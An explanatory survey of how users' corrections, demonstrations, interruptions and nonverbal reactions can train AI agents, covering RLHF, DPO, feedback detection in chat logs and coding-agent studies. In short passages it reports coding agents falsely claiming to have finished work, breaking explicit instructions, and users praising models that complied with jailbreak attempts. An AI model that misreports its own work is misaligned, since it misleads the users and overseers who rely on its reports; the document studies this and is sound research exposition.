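# Live feedback to AI agents: how corrections, demonstrations and reactions become training signals, and how far they can be trusted

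## What live feedback is and how an agent can learn from it

Live feedback is anything a person says or does while using an AI agent that indicates how well the agent is doing. An agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts as well as answers, for example by editing files, running commands, booking flights or moving a robot arm. Users complain, rephrase their requests, say thanks, correct the agent's work by hand and sometimes switch it off. Developers can record these reactions and use them to change the agent's behaviour, within the same conversation or in a later version of the model. The reactions are attractive as training material because ordinary use produces them, but they are also ambiguous, sometimes mistaken and occasionally dishonest.

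### Four kinds of feedback in one session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a script that imports a spreadsheet of customer orders. The agent writes the script, runs it and reports success. She opens the result, sees that an order from 3 April is now dated 4 March, and types, "This is wrong. The dates are day first." The agent changes how it reads dates, but the new version silently drops every row it cannot parse. She stops the agent and writes the missing error handling herself. Later, the agent offers two layouts for a summary page, and she picks the shorter one.

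"This is wrong" is an evaluative signal, which rates the output without specifying what to change. "The dates are day first" is a corrective signal because it identifies the fault. The lines she wrote are a demonstration, an example of the right behaviour. She also made a small takeover by stopping the agent and working in its place for a while. Her choice between the layouts is a preference, which ranks one output above another but doesn't establish that either is good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that both answers in a comparison may be wrong.

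*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a comparison as the relative version of a rating, and a correction as the relative version of a demonstration. Her error handling makes sense by itself, but "the dates are day first" means little without the script it refers to, so a useful log has to keep the agent's output next to the reaction. These four kinds of feedback are a simplification. The survey in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also covers others, such as visual milestones and nonverbal reactions.

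Sessions like this one are common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding-agent sessions and found that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted or pushed back on about half of their prompts. The developers had opted in to public logging and a language model assigned most of the labels, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. It also depends on what counts as pushback. *SWE-chat* counts a message that supplies missing information as a correction, while *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, excludes information that the agent could not have had. "The dates are day first" is pushback under both definitions only if the agent could have worked out the date order from the spreadsheet.

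Without such messages, mistakes tend to go uncorrected. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted, and found a visible resolution in 9.33% of them. Of those resolutions, 91.49% required explicit pushback from the developer. The second figure is partly an artefact, because the study identifies episodes by developers' corrections and pushback and so misses errors that agents quietly fix themselves.

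### Users and paid annotators

Much of the human feedback behind today's chat assistants has come from paid annotators. Lambert describes how a laboratory signs with a vendor, agrees on detailed written instructions and receives labels in weekly batches, with a smaller contract lasting perhaps six weeks and costing about $500,000. The annotator typically reads a prompt, sees two answers and marks which is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, used contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI and screened partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings.

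The developer with the spreadsheet has not been screened or given instructions, and she sees only one answer. She reacts because she wants her orders imported. But she knows what the task was for and has opened the file, whereas an annotator without the file would have to judge the script by how it reads. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues from this contrast that annotated data capture static judgements made out of context and grow only with the labelling budget, while users' reactions follow their changing goals and grow with use.

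That argument holds where the user can see the outcome. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested small agents with two kinds of simulated users. Shoppers knew whether the agent had bought the right thing. Customers of a service desk saw only the conversation, not the company's database, and most of what the agent learned from them was failures they had thanked it for. An annotator with access to the database would have judged the agent's work more accurately. The distinction between users and annotators is also becoming less clear. Lambert notes that chat applications now show ordinary users two answers and ask which they prefer, so users are doing annotation without being paid or given instructions.

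### Three places a correction can go

The easiest way for an agent to learn from "the dates are day first" is to use it in the conversation where she typed it. A language model takes the conversation so far as its input each time it replies, so the sentence affects every later reply without any training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it requires only processing some extra text. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that models often revise their answers successfully after such a message, but that developers then typically discard what the user revealed. The effect ends with the session, or earlier if the conversation exceeds the model's input limit. A correction can also fail immediately. In one SWE-chat session, an agent kept changing the wrong animation parameter while the user corrected it.

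A stored memory lasts longer. Software around the model saves the correction as text and adds it back to the input when a later task seems to call for it. The model itself doesn't change. Someone or something has to decide what to keep and how widely it applies (this customer's files write dates with the day first, but the next customer's may not), and the stored rules take up room. An entry lasts until someone edits or deletes it, and it normally serves one user or one project. The agent may still not obey it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 29 checks from real corrections of coding agents. In this small test, agents with Mem0, a memory system, violated 57.5% of the checks that applied, which is not much lower than the 68.4% for agents with no stored rules.

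Finally, developers can train the correction into the model's weights, the numbers inside the neural network that determine its behaviour. This takes computing time and usually a collection of examples instead of a single remark. Developers also need to check everything else the model does, because networks trained on new material tend to lose older skills. Once trained in, the lesson takes up no room in the input and applies for everyone who uses that model. This is also true of a false lesson, and nobody can delete it the way they could delete a line from a memory file.

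Learning stored in a model's weights isn't necessarily permanent. Kongsilp trained a small add-on to a frozen model every night on recent successes. In four of five runs with the best method for interpreting user reactions, performance stayed close for two weeks to that of an agent that learned from the true outcomes, then declined.

### The training methods

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next word or action. For a language model, it is a probability distribution, written π(y | x), which gives the chance that the model produces reply y after context x. Every method of training the weights changes these probabilities.

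*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on a context and a good reply, making each successive word of the reply more probable. The developer's error handling could serve directly as the reply, but a bare "this is wrong" could not, because it contains nothing to imitate.

*Reinforcement learning* can use it because this method works from scores. The model tries something, the attempt receives a number called the *reward*, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. After much random switching, it settles on heating when the room is cold. No instrument measures whether a reply is good the way a thermometer measures temperature, so developers often train a *reward model* on human judgements and use it to score replies. Its score r(x, y) is only a proxy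 for what people want, and hard optimisation will produce bad replies that score well.

As a brake, developers penalise distance from the model they started with, π_ref. They measure it by the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which for two distributions p and q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. If the old model answered yes or no with equal probability and the new one answers yes nine times in ten, the divergence of new from old is about 0.37. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

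$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

the average reward minus the penalty. A larger β holds the model closer to where it began.

A *preference pair* consists of two replies to the same context, one of them marked as better. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. With y⁺ for the better reply and y⁻ for the worse, it minimises

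$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first fraction tells how much more probable the better reply has become since training began, the second does the same for the worse one, and the loss falls as the two move apart. Take β = 0.1. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.693. Once the model has doubled the probability of the better reply and halved that of the worse, the loss is 0.626.

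A live session rarely yields a pair of replies to compare, because the user sees only one reply and complains about it. The system has to produce the other itself. Jin and colleagues have the model rewrite its answer in response to the complaint, while Kongsilp's agent makes a second attempt. In both cases, something must confirm that the new version is better, and the user may have left by then. None of these methods trains directly on the words of a correction, so the system must first turn "The dates are day first" into a reply to imitate, a score or a pair.

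Data are *on-policy* when they come from the version of the model being trained, and *off-policy* when they come from another model. A model learns little from a complaint about a mistake it never makes. Lambert notes that people working on preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for replies from a closely related model, and he concedes that the need for such data is not well documented. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen and Olmo models on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and they acknowledge that this biases their training objective. A deployed agent continually collects on-policy data, which seems one of the better arguments for learning live, although every update makes the data already logged slightly more off-policy.

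### From button presses to deployed agents

In the late 2000s, researchers were already training simple agents by having a person press buttons to mark good and bad moves. TAMER is the best-known of these systems. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024) surveys 134 articles from 2011 to 2022 on such collaboration between people and learning agents. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) brought live feedback to open-ended chat. Other chatbots that learned after release followed, including Meta's BlenderBot 3 in 2022. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, and attention shifted to training on comparisons that people were paid to make. Researchers returned to live feedback in 2025 with a paper by Jin and colleagues (Jason Weston co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 one), and in 2026 with work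 by Kleine Buening and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Kongsilp. The company Cursor also used it in production for its coding model.

Hancock and colleagues' 2019 chatbot already had many of the parts that later systems use. They trained it on three tasks: choosing the next thing to say, estimating whether the person it was talking to was satisfied, and predicting the feedback it would receive. When the satisfaction estimate was above 0.5, the chatbot stored the person's latest message as an example of good conversation and carried on. When it was below 0.5, the chatbot replied "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer. The researchers then retrained the model on these answers without cleaning or checking them.

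The timing of the question matters because a chatbot that asks too often is a nuisance. Asking whenever the model was unsure what to say worked poorly. On a 0-to-1 measure that penalizes both missed mistakes and false alarms, uncertainty scored at most 0.56, while a classifier trained on 1,000 rated exchanges scored 0.84. The classifier's task was easier because it could use the partner's reaction to a mistake, such as "What are you talking about?"

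In the main test, the model had to pick a person's actual reply out of 20 candidates. Trained on 20,000 conventional examples, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 examples of each new type raised this to 39.7%. In training, 20,000 answers to the question helped about as much as 60,000 ordinary messages. Retraining halfway through, so that the second half of the answers dealt with the newer model's mistakes, added another 0.4 points, which is slight evidence in favour of on-policy data. When the researchers instead trained the chatbot on whichever of its own lines seemed to have pleased people, accuracy fell to 22.7%.

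It is doubtful how far this carries over to present systems. The partners were crowdworkers told to chat, so they had no task of their own that could fail, and the chatbot selected its lines from a fixed stock instead of writing them. The benefit also shrank to 1.6 points when the model started from the full set of 131,000 conventional examples. The partners' answers are more relevant today. In a sample of 200 answers to the chatbot's direct request for a demonstration, 53% were lines it could have used word for word. Another 24.5% contained a usable line within a suggestion, 14.5% were instructions such as "answer the question about having children!", and 8% listed several options.

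## What users say when an agent gets something wrong

Users who are unhappy with an answer often rephrase their question or ask for the missing part instead of complaining. Anyone who wants to train a model on such reactions must first recognise them. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts them into five types. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a lentil soup recipe for four people and gets one that serves two and gives no cooking time.

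| Type of reaction | What the user might type | Cases found in LMSYS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "Give me a lentil soup recipe that feeds four." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, this serves two. I'm cooking for four." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's not right." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "How long does it cook?" | 24 |
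| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The counts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers took the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 reactions in 77 of the remaining 223.

"That's not right" is an evaluative signal, and "No, this serves two" is a corrective one. The two most common types of feedback, rephrased requests and requests for clarification, are harder to recognise. A rephrased request doesn't mention the failed answer, so it is recognisable as feedback only when compared with the original request. A request for clarification counts as feedback only if the user asks for something the answer should have contained. "How long does it cook?" counts, but "What bread goes with it?" is a new question.

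Annotators therefore have to judge what a complete answer would have been, and they don't always agree. A second annotator reviewed 68 of the conversations, and Cohen's kappa for what counted as feedback was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both annotators saw feedback, they chose the same type 79% of the time.

Praise is rare because thanking a chatbot gets the user nothing, while correcting it may get a better answer. Jin and colleagues note that satisfied users often just leave.

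Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that feedback becomes more common as models improve, because people expect more of them and talk to them more naturally. In 100 conversations with Hancock and colleagues' 2019 chatbot, other annotators found only 11 such reactions, although they marked 48 errors. The LMSYS sample had about 41 per 100, excluding praise. But the 2019 crowdworkers had no task of their own, which may explain the difference just as well.

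### How much of a conversation is feedback

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. Opening requests made up 27.07% of the messages and new requests another 40.40%. In 26.51%, the user stayed with the same task but refined the request or reacted to the answer, which the researchers call a re-attempt with feedback. For example, one user had asked for a 2,000-word essay and then typed "i said 2000 + word". Re-attempts without feedback made up 4.77% and praise 1.25%. Opening requests can't be feedback, and if they are excluded, re-attempts with feedback make up about 36% of the remaining messages and praise 1.7%.

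After the fifth turn, re-attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages. That figure probably overstates how often people were dissatisfied, because GPT-4o classified each message using only that message and the first request of the conversation, without the answer the user was reacting to. Someone who spends ten messages developing one story could easily produce a string of re-attempts even if every reply was fine. In one of the published examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in an apparently fictional world, gets an answer, and asks how different social classes there see it. The second question is labelled a re-attempt with feedback, but a satisfied user could as easily have asked it. Long conversations are also unusual in WildChat, where the average is 2.54 turns.

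Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, instead read whole conversations and labelled them by hand. They used the same five types to label every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 when they also had to tell praise from complaint, and 0.60 on the exact type. They found the following shares of messages with feedback:

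| User message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The paper's text says only that feedback makes up "more than half" of user messages in later turns, which is consistent with 96% and 99% but an odd way to describe them. The table's columns add up to 148 and 179 messages, but it lists the number annotated as 227 and 206. The LMSYS conversations were also not a random sample, because the researchers reused the ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but it seems safe to conclude that feedback is common in long conversations and becomes more common as they go on, since Jin and colleagues found the same pattern by another method.

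### Finding feedback automatically

Nobody can read a million conversations by hand, so both groups turned to language models for the larger job. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and their procedure has four steps:

1. They discard conversations with only one user message, because these can't contain a reaction.
2. They give the model a prompt that describes the five types, with a short example of each, followed by the conversation.
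3. The model copies out each passage of feedback and names its type, in a fixed format that a program can read.
4. A script checks that the copied words really occur in one of the user's messages and that the type is one of the five. It throws away anything that fails.

The last step catches invented quotations but not bad judgements. In the hand-labelled conversations, the annotator found 101 passages of feedback. The model marked 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the annotator's. Its *precision*, the share of marked passages that were correct, was 43%. Its *recall*, the share of real feedback that it found, was about 58%. It got both the passage and the type of feedback right in only 38 cases, though it never confused praise with a complaint.

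The list of types was essential. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral for any passage that revealed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages, and none matched the annotator's. It often picked the user's original request, which came before any answer. Asking Mixtral how confident it was didn't help either, because it gave the top score to over 96% of the passages it found.

The method extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from all the LMSYS conversations that were long enough. If precision stayed at 43%, fewer than half of these are genuine. The researchers say that many of the false alarms are debatable. In one case, a user asked a chatbot how it worked and, after it explained, typed, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labeled this a request for clarification, while the annotator had treated it as a new question.

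Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It includes four worked examples and requires a label for every user message after the first, with "no feedback" among the options. On three-message excerpts (a request, an answer and a reaction), recall rose from 44.9% with the older prompt to 69.2%. On whole conversations, recall rose only from 27.0% to 35.9%, partly because the new prompt marked more messages as feedback, and precision fell from 76.0% to 61.1%.

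So the model missed nearly two thirds of the feedback when it had to read a whole conversation. The excerpts are easier because the last message is always feedback on the answer just above it. In a full conversation, the model has to work out whether each message reacts to anything, and to what. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* gives the example of a complaint in the eighth turn that makes sense only in light of an instruction in the third. Much feedback also doesn't explicitly express dissatisfaction. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", an example from Liu and colleagues, reads like an ordinary request unless the reader notices that the plot should already have had a label. Some of the misses probably reflect disagreement about where feedback begins, since the human annotators disagreed too.

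Even these scores need caution, because they are inconsistent. On whole conversations, the new prompt's accuracy was 41.6% on the yes-or-no question of whether a message contained feedback, but 55.4% when the model also had to separate praise from complaints. Merging praise and complaints into one category can't add errors, so the two scores can't describe the same set of answers. The conversations should also be the same in both cases, yet the yes-or-no results are possible only if about two thirds of the messages contained feedback, and the three-way results only if about a quarter did. The recall of 35.9% is better read as a sign that the detector missed a lot of feedback than as a precise measurement.

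Newer models seem to do considerably better, at least with a second check. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, GPT-5.4 read entire coding sessions and listed the episodes in which the developer had pushed back. This first pass produced many false alarms, mainly because the model flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't objected to, or because its criticism of the agent relied on files or actions that the log didn't show. A second pass checked whether the quoted evidence supported each claim, and it rejected 46% of the 29,896 episodes. Two experts then examined 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93%. On 30 sessions they rated coverage at 1.77 out of 2, where 2 means that the list had missed nothing.

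These results aren't directly comparable with the chat figures, because the model was looking for breakdowns in coding work instead of labelling every message, and a rating of coverage is looser than a count of misses. But GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, is a poor guide to how well detection can work now.

### Praise and improper requests

Praise is easy to recognize, but it can be a misleading training signal because the user may be praising the model for fulfilling a request it should have refused. In each of two chat collections, LMSYS and WildChat, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 user requests that led to praise with 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. They scored each request with Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a text is. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. Reading through them, the researchers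 found that users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request.

In LMSYS, many of the praised requests were attempts at *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules. Users praised the model to encourage it to continue, so a developer who treated the praise as a sign of quality would be rewarding behaviour that safety training is supposed to prevent. The praised requests in LMSYS were also less specific and less demanding than average, scoring 0.18 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, against 0.31 for random ones. In WildChat, praised requests scored slightly above average, at 0.33 against 0.31. The difference may come from the users, since LMSYS collected its conversations from a site where people test models, often with odd or ill-defined tasks, while WildChat is closer to everyday use.

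The evidence is limited. The difference in toxicity was small, and the researchers don't count how many of the praised requests were improper. They also used an automatic detector to find the praise, and in their own test on whole conversations, only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. They do show that some praise follows compliance with improper requests, especially where people are testing a model's limits. That was enough for them to focus on complaints in their training experiments.

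Most complaints seem to be about unsatisfactory answers rather than the model's refusal of improper requests. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers in every group, and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

### Interrupting and correcting coding agents

Chatbot users usually react after reading the answer, but users of a coding agent can also stop it partway through a task, which may take several minutes. Most of the objections that Baumann and colleagues recorded still came after the agent had finished. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in 45.7%.

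Besides corrections, their labels for pushback include *rejections*, where the user undoes or refuses the work, and *failure reports*, where the user tells the agent that the result is broken. In one failure report, the user sent a screenshot of a feature still not working after the agent said it had fixed it. Chat users can report failures too, if they run the code or try the recipe, but the chat feedback types have no separate category for such evidence.

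Users often interrupt an agent just as it leaves its planning stage. That step was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it accounts for only 0.1% of its actions overall. These users had apparently read the plan and wanted to change it before the agent touched any code. Other interruptions come later. One user asked for an update to a README file, saw the agent start running installation commands, stopped it and repeated the request word for word. In the chat scheme that would be a plain repetition, because only the agent's actions show what had gone wrong.

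Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed their mind about what they wanted. A system that treated every interruption as a failure would mislabel many of these.

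A higher rate of interruption does not show that an agent is getting worse. Anthropic found that users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The more experienced users were also more willing to let the agent act without approving each step. Newcomers tend to check every action beforehand, so they have less reason to interrupt. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

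The two sources disagree about how often the agent asks for clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude Code does so more often than people interrupt it, particularly on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with the agent asking questions in only about 3% of turns, and call the gap surprising. Their users were volunteers and may not be typical, but this doesn't obviously explain why the agent would ask them fewer questions.

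In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, developers' most common complaint was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction, which occurred in 38.33% of episodes. In 26.95%, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, for instance by building an endlessly scrolling list when the developer had asked for pagination and meant separate pages. In 22.58%, it had given a false account of its own work, such as claiming to have finished. Faulty code came fourth, at 17.82%. An episode could fall into more than one category. Broken instructions were more common among agents run from a command line (49.49%) than among those built into a code editor (32.26%).

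Developers described their own behaviour similarly in the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They said they stepped in mainly when an agent strayed from the task's intent, scope or direction. When asked where they would like an agent to stop and check with them, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

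The 45.7% pushback rate and the 36% of follow-up messages in WildChat are defined too differently to show whether coding agents annoy people more than chatbots do. The model that labelled pushback was given the whole conversation up to that point, whereas the one that labelled WildChat was given only the opening request. A clearer difference is that chat users mostly react to the content of an answer, while developers also object to how the agent worked, what it touched and what it claimed to have done.

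Developers also correct some errors without sending a message. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers who find an error on review either prompt the agent again or fix the code by hand. They fix it by hand when the change is simple or when they expect more prompting to waste time. A detector that reads only messages will miss these fixes. Baumann and colleagues could see some of them because their data link each session to the code the developer finally saved. In that data, developers had deleted about 30% of the lines that agents wrote.

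## Tone of voice, facial expression, gaze and gesture

Someone watching a household robot set a glass down on the edge of a table may gasp, frown or stare at the glass before saying a word. Reactions like these take no effort, and robotics researchers have long tried to train robots on them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) lists small robots that learned from smiles, frowns, laughter and signs of discomfort. Researchers also found early on that such reactions can be hard to interpret. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (2016), people smiled or nodded when a robot got something right and frowned or looked away when it didn't, but some were much less expressive than others, and some reacted in ways that made it hard to tell approval from disapproval.

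### From a frown to a signal

Most systems that use such reactions record the person, match the recording in time with what the agent was doing, and convert it into a score or a target. They then act on the result or train on it.

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that uses people's reactions to detect its errors as it works. Cameras film the user's face, and OpenFace software converts the video into *action units*, which measure individual facial movements such as a raised eyebrow. A classifier then labels each moment as a possible reaction to an error or not. The system flags an error if more than half of a four-second window is labelled as a reaction and the robot is moving or has moved in the previous three seconds. The movement condition is there because a frown while the arm is still is probably about something else.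 After flagging an error, the robot pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the user reports no problem, the classifier becomes less sensitive for a while. GPT-4 handles speech, separating explicit complaints from vaguer remarks that might be reactions to an error.

The researchers compared this robot with one that waited for users to report errors, with 14 people in each group. When people were building a bench, it detected errors after 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 for the other robot. When they were packing boxes, the averages were 4.8 and 6.7 seconds. Of the errors it detected, it picked up 38.5% during assembly and 53.8% during packing from faces and vague remarks, and users reported the rest outright. Some of the gain came from users reporting errors sooner. In the packing task, they did so after 4.0 seconds with the robot that asked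 questions and after 6.7 with the other. The researchers didn't measure how often the robot asked when nothing was wrong, though participants didn't seem to mind.

### Learning a task from faces

That robot doesn't get better at packing, because it only adjusts its own sensitivity. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used people's faces to work out what an agent should be trying to do. The 17 participants, mostly computer science students, watched a bus drive around an 8-by-8 grid in a simulation called Robotaxi. The bus earned $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on its earnings. The bus switched at random between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. Participants knew that the researchers were recording their reactions,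 but nobody asked them to teach the bus.

OpenFace extracted action units and head movements from the videos. From a short window of these measurements, a neural network predicted the probability that each reward (+6, −1 or −5) had just occurred. It received no information about the game, so that it could later work on other tasks. The researchers had also marked seven gestures by hand, including nods, pouts and eye-rolls, and trained the network to predict them, which helped it learn from a small dataset.

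A single prediction is weak evidence, so the system combines many. Three rewards can belong to three kinds of object in six ways. If m is one of these assignments, q the reward event and x the person's reaction, the system updates its belief by

$$P(m\mid q,x)\;\propto\;P(q\mid x,m)\,P(m).$$

Suppose that all six assignments start out equally likely, the bus hits a parked car, and the network gives probabilities of 0.5 to −5, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to +6. The probability that parked cars are worth −5 rises from a third to a half. After four collisions in total, with the same prediction each time, it reaches 87%. This works only if the reactions are independent evidence, which they wouldn't be if the person were in a bad mood throughout the session.

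In the main test, the network ranked the three objects by value using a session it hadn't trained on. The researchers scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guesses. The network did significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024, or 0.0207 without the hand-marked gestures). Six of the researchers tried the same task, watching participants' faces beside a version of the game that disguised the objects. Their scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57 and averaged 0.21, which wasn't reliably better than guessing (p = 0.078). On the sessions the researchers had watched, the network mostly struggled with the same participants they did, probably because some of the faces didn't contain much information.

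In a live test with ten new people, the bus changed its behaviour in response to their reactions. It beat a random policy in nine sessions, but the system became confident in only three that passengers were worth the most. Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to run this test at home with unpaid friends, which may have weakened the reactions.

They also applied a network trained on Robotaxi to a real robot arm that sorted objects into a recycling bin. For this task, the network classified reactions only as positive or negative. Its scores, averaged over each movement sequence and over 14 participants, ranked eight sequences in an order that correlated with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). That is a good result for a new task, but all 14 participants had also contributed to the training data, and a robot in a kitchen will usually have only one person's face to observe.

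### How people say "yes" and "no"

Voice assistants receive a speaker's *prosody*, the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech, but can't see facial expressions. Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, tested what prosody adds by restricting teachers to the words "yes" and "no". Fourteen teachers guided an agent around a grid to collect a nut and take it to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. Another participant was in fact controlling the agent, and heard the teacher but saw only an empty grid.

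Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" with significantly different loudness and energy from "yes", generally louder and with more energy. Seven used a different pitch. Duration and repetition showed no such pattern. But speech recognition can already tell "yes" from "no", so tone is worth having only if it also reveals how good or bad a move was. The researchers measured this by the move's *advantage*,

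$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

where Q(s, a) is the return expected from taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards, and V(s) is the return from playing perfectly throughout. The advantage is zero for the best move and negative for any other. Loudness and energy correlated significantly with it for only three teachers, and weakly. One teacher's correlation was negative, and none held across the whole group. The researchers had also given each measurement a minus sign when the word was "no", so even these correlations partly reflect the word.

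They nevertheless tried adding tone to TAMER, the older method that learns from button presses, using recordings from the four sessions with complete logs. For three of the four teachers, the agent learned significantly more of the best moves from words and tone than from words alone, but the average difference across the four was not significant.

In a separate pilot, one person played three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no". In Seaquest and Space Invaders, a higher-pitched "yes" went with larger gains and a higher-pitched "no" with smaller gains or losses. In Ms. Pac-Man, these correlations were weak and not significant. The researchers then trained a reward model on the player's demonstrations, with an extra term that pushed its scores for two moments closer together if the player had said the same word at a similar pitch. Agents trained on this reward model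 scored higher in all three games:

| Game | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.0 | 663.3 |
| Seaquest | 679.3 | 704.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,235.2 | 1,781.3 |

These figures come from the best of three training runs. The comparison also has no version that used the words without the pitch, so the improvement might come entirely from knowing when the player said "yes" or "no".

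### Showing which object is meant

A correction like "not that one" is hard to use without knowing which object the person means. Pointing and gaze can identify the object or place, so they give the robot a target rather than a score. To interpret pointing, a robot can estimate a line from the person's eye through the fingertip and choose the object closest to it. The same angular error produces a larger miss at a greater distance. If the estimate is off by five degrees, the line misses an object three metres away by about 26 centimetres, which is enough to select the wrong cup on a crowded table.

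Gaze is harder to interpret because people look at many things they aren't referring to. *Grounding Task Assistance with Multimodal Cues from a Single Demonstration* (2025) used recorded eye movements to help GPT-4o understand a demonstration and then assist with the same task. With gaze, GPT-4o scored 55.4% when given a correct task description and 52.4% when it had to infer one. Speech had no such drop. Gaze and speech together scored 62.2%, and adding a summary of the demonstration raised this to 66.5%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 40.9% with gaze. Gaze therefore seems most useful as a supplement to speech, at least for demonstrations. A glance during a complaint may be easier to interpret, since the words narrow down what the person could mean.

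### What multimodal models pick up

Multimodal language models, which accept sound or images as well as text, could in principle replace these specialised classifiers, but they aren't yet dependable. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models on spoken requests. Seven detected strong acted anger, but none reported a mildly frustrated tone unless the words were frustrated too. In the two models whose internals the researchers could inspect, the tone was detectable inside the network but faded towards the answer. A commercial program generated the voices, so real users may sound different. Still, the failure matters because people using voice assistants are probably mildly frustrated more often than very angry.

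Adding images doesn't reliably help either. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives preliminary scores for Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's model for robots. From text alone, the model scored 0.296 at detecting a robot's errors or competence, slightly above the 0.26 published for GPT-4o-mini. On the related task of identifying which social attribute was involved, adding a video frame lowered its accuracy from 0.382 to 0.342. *Multimodal Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Personalized Digital Health Interventions* (2026) reports that when models looked for hesitation in video, their results depended substantially on the wording of the prompt.

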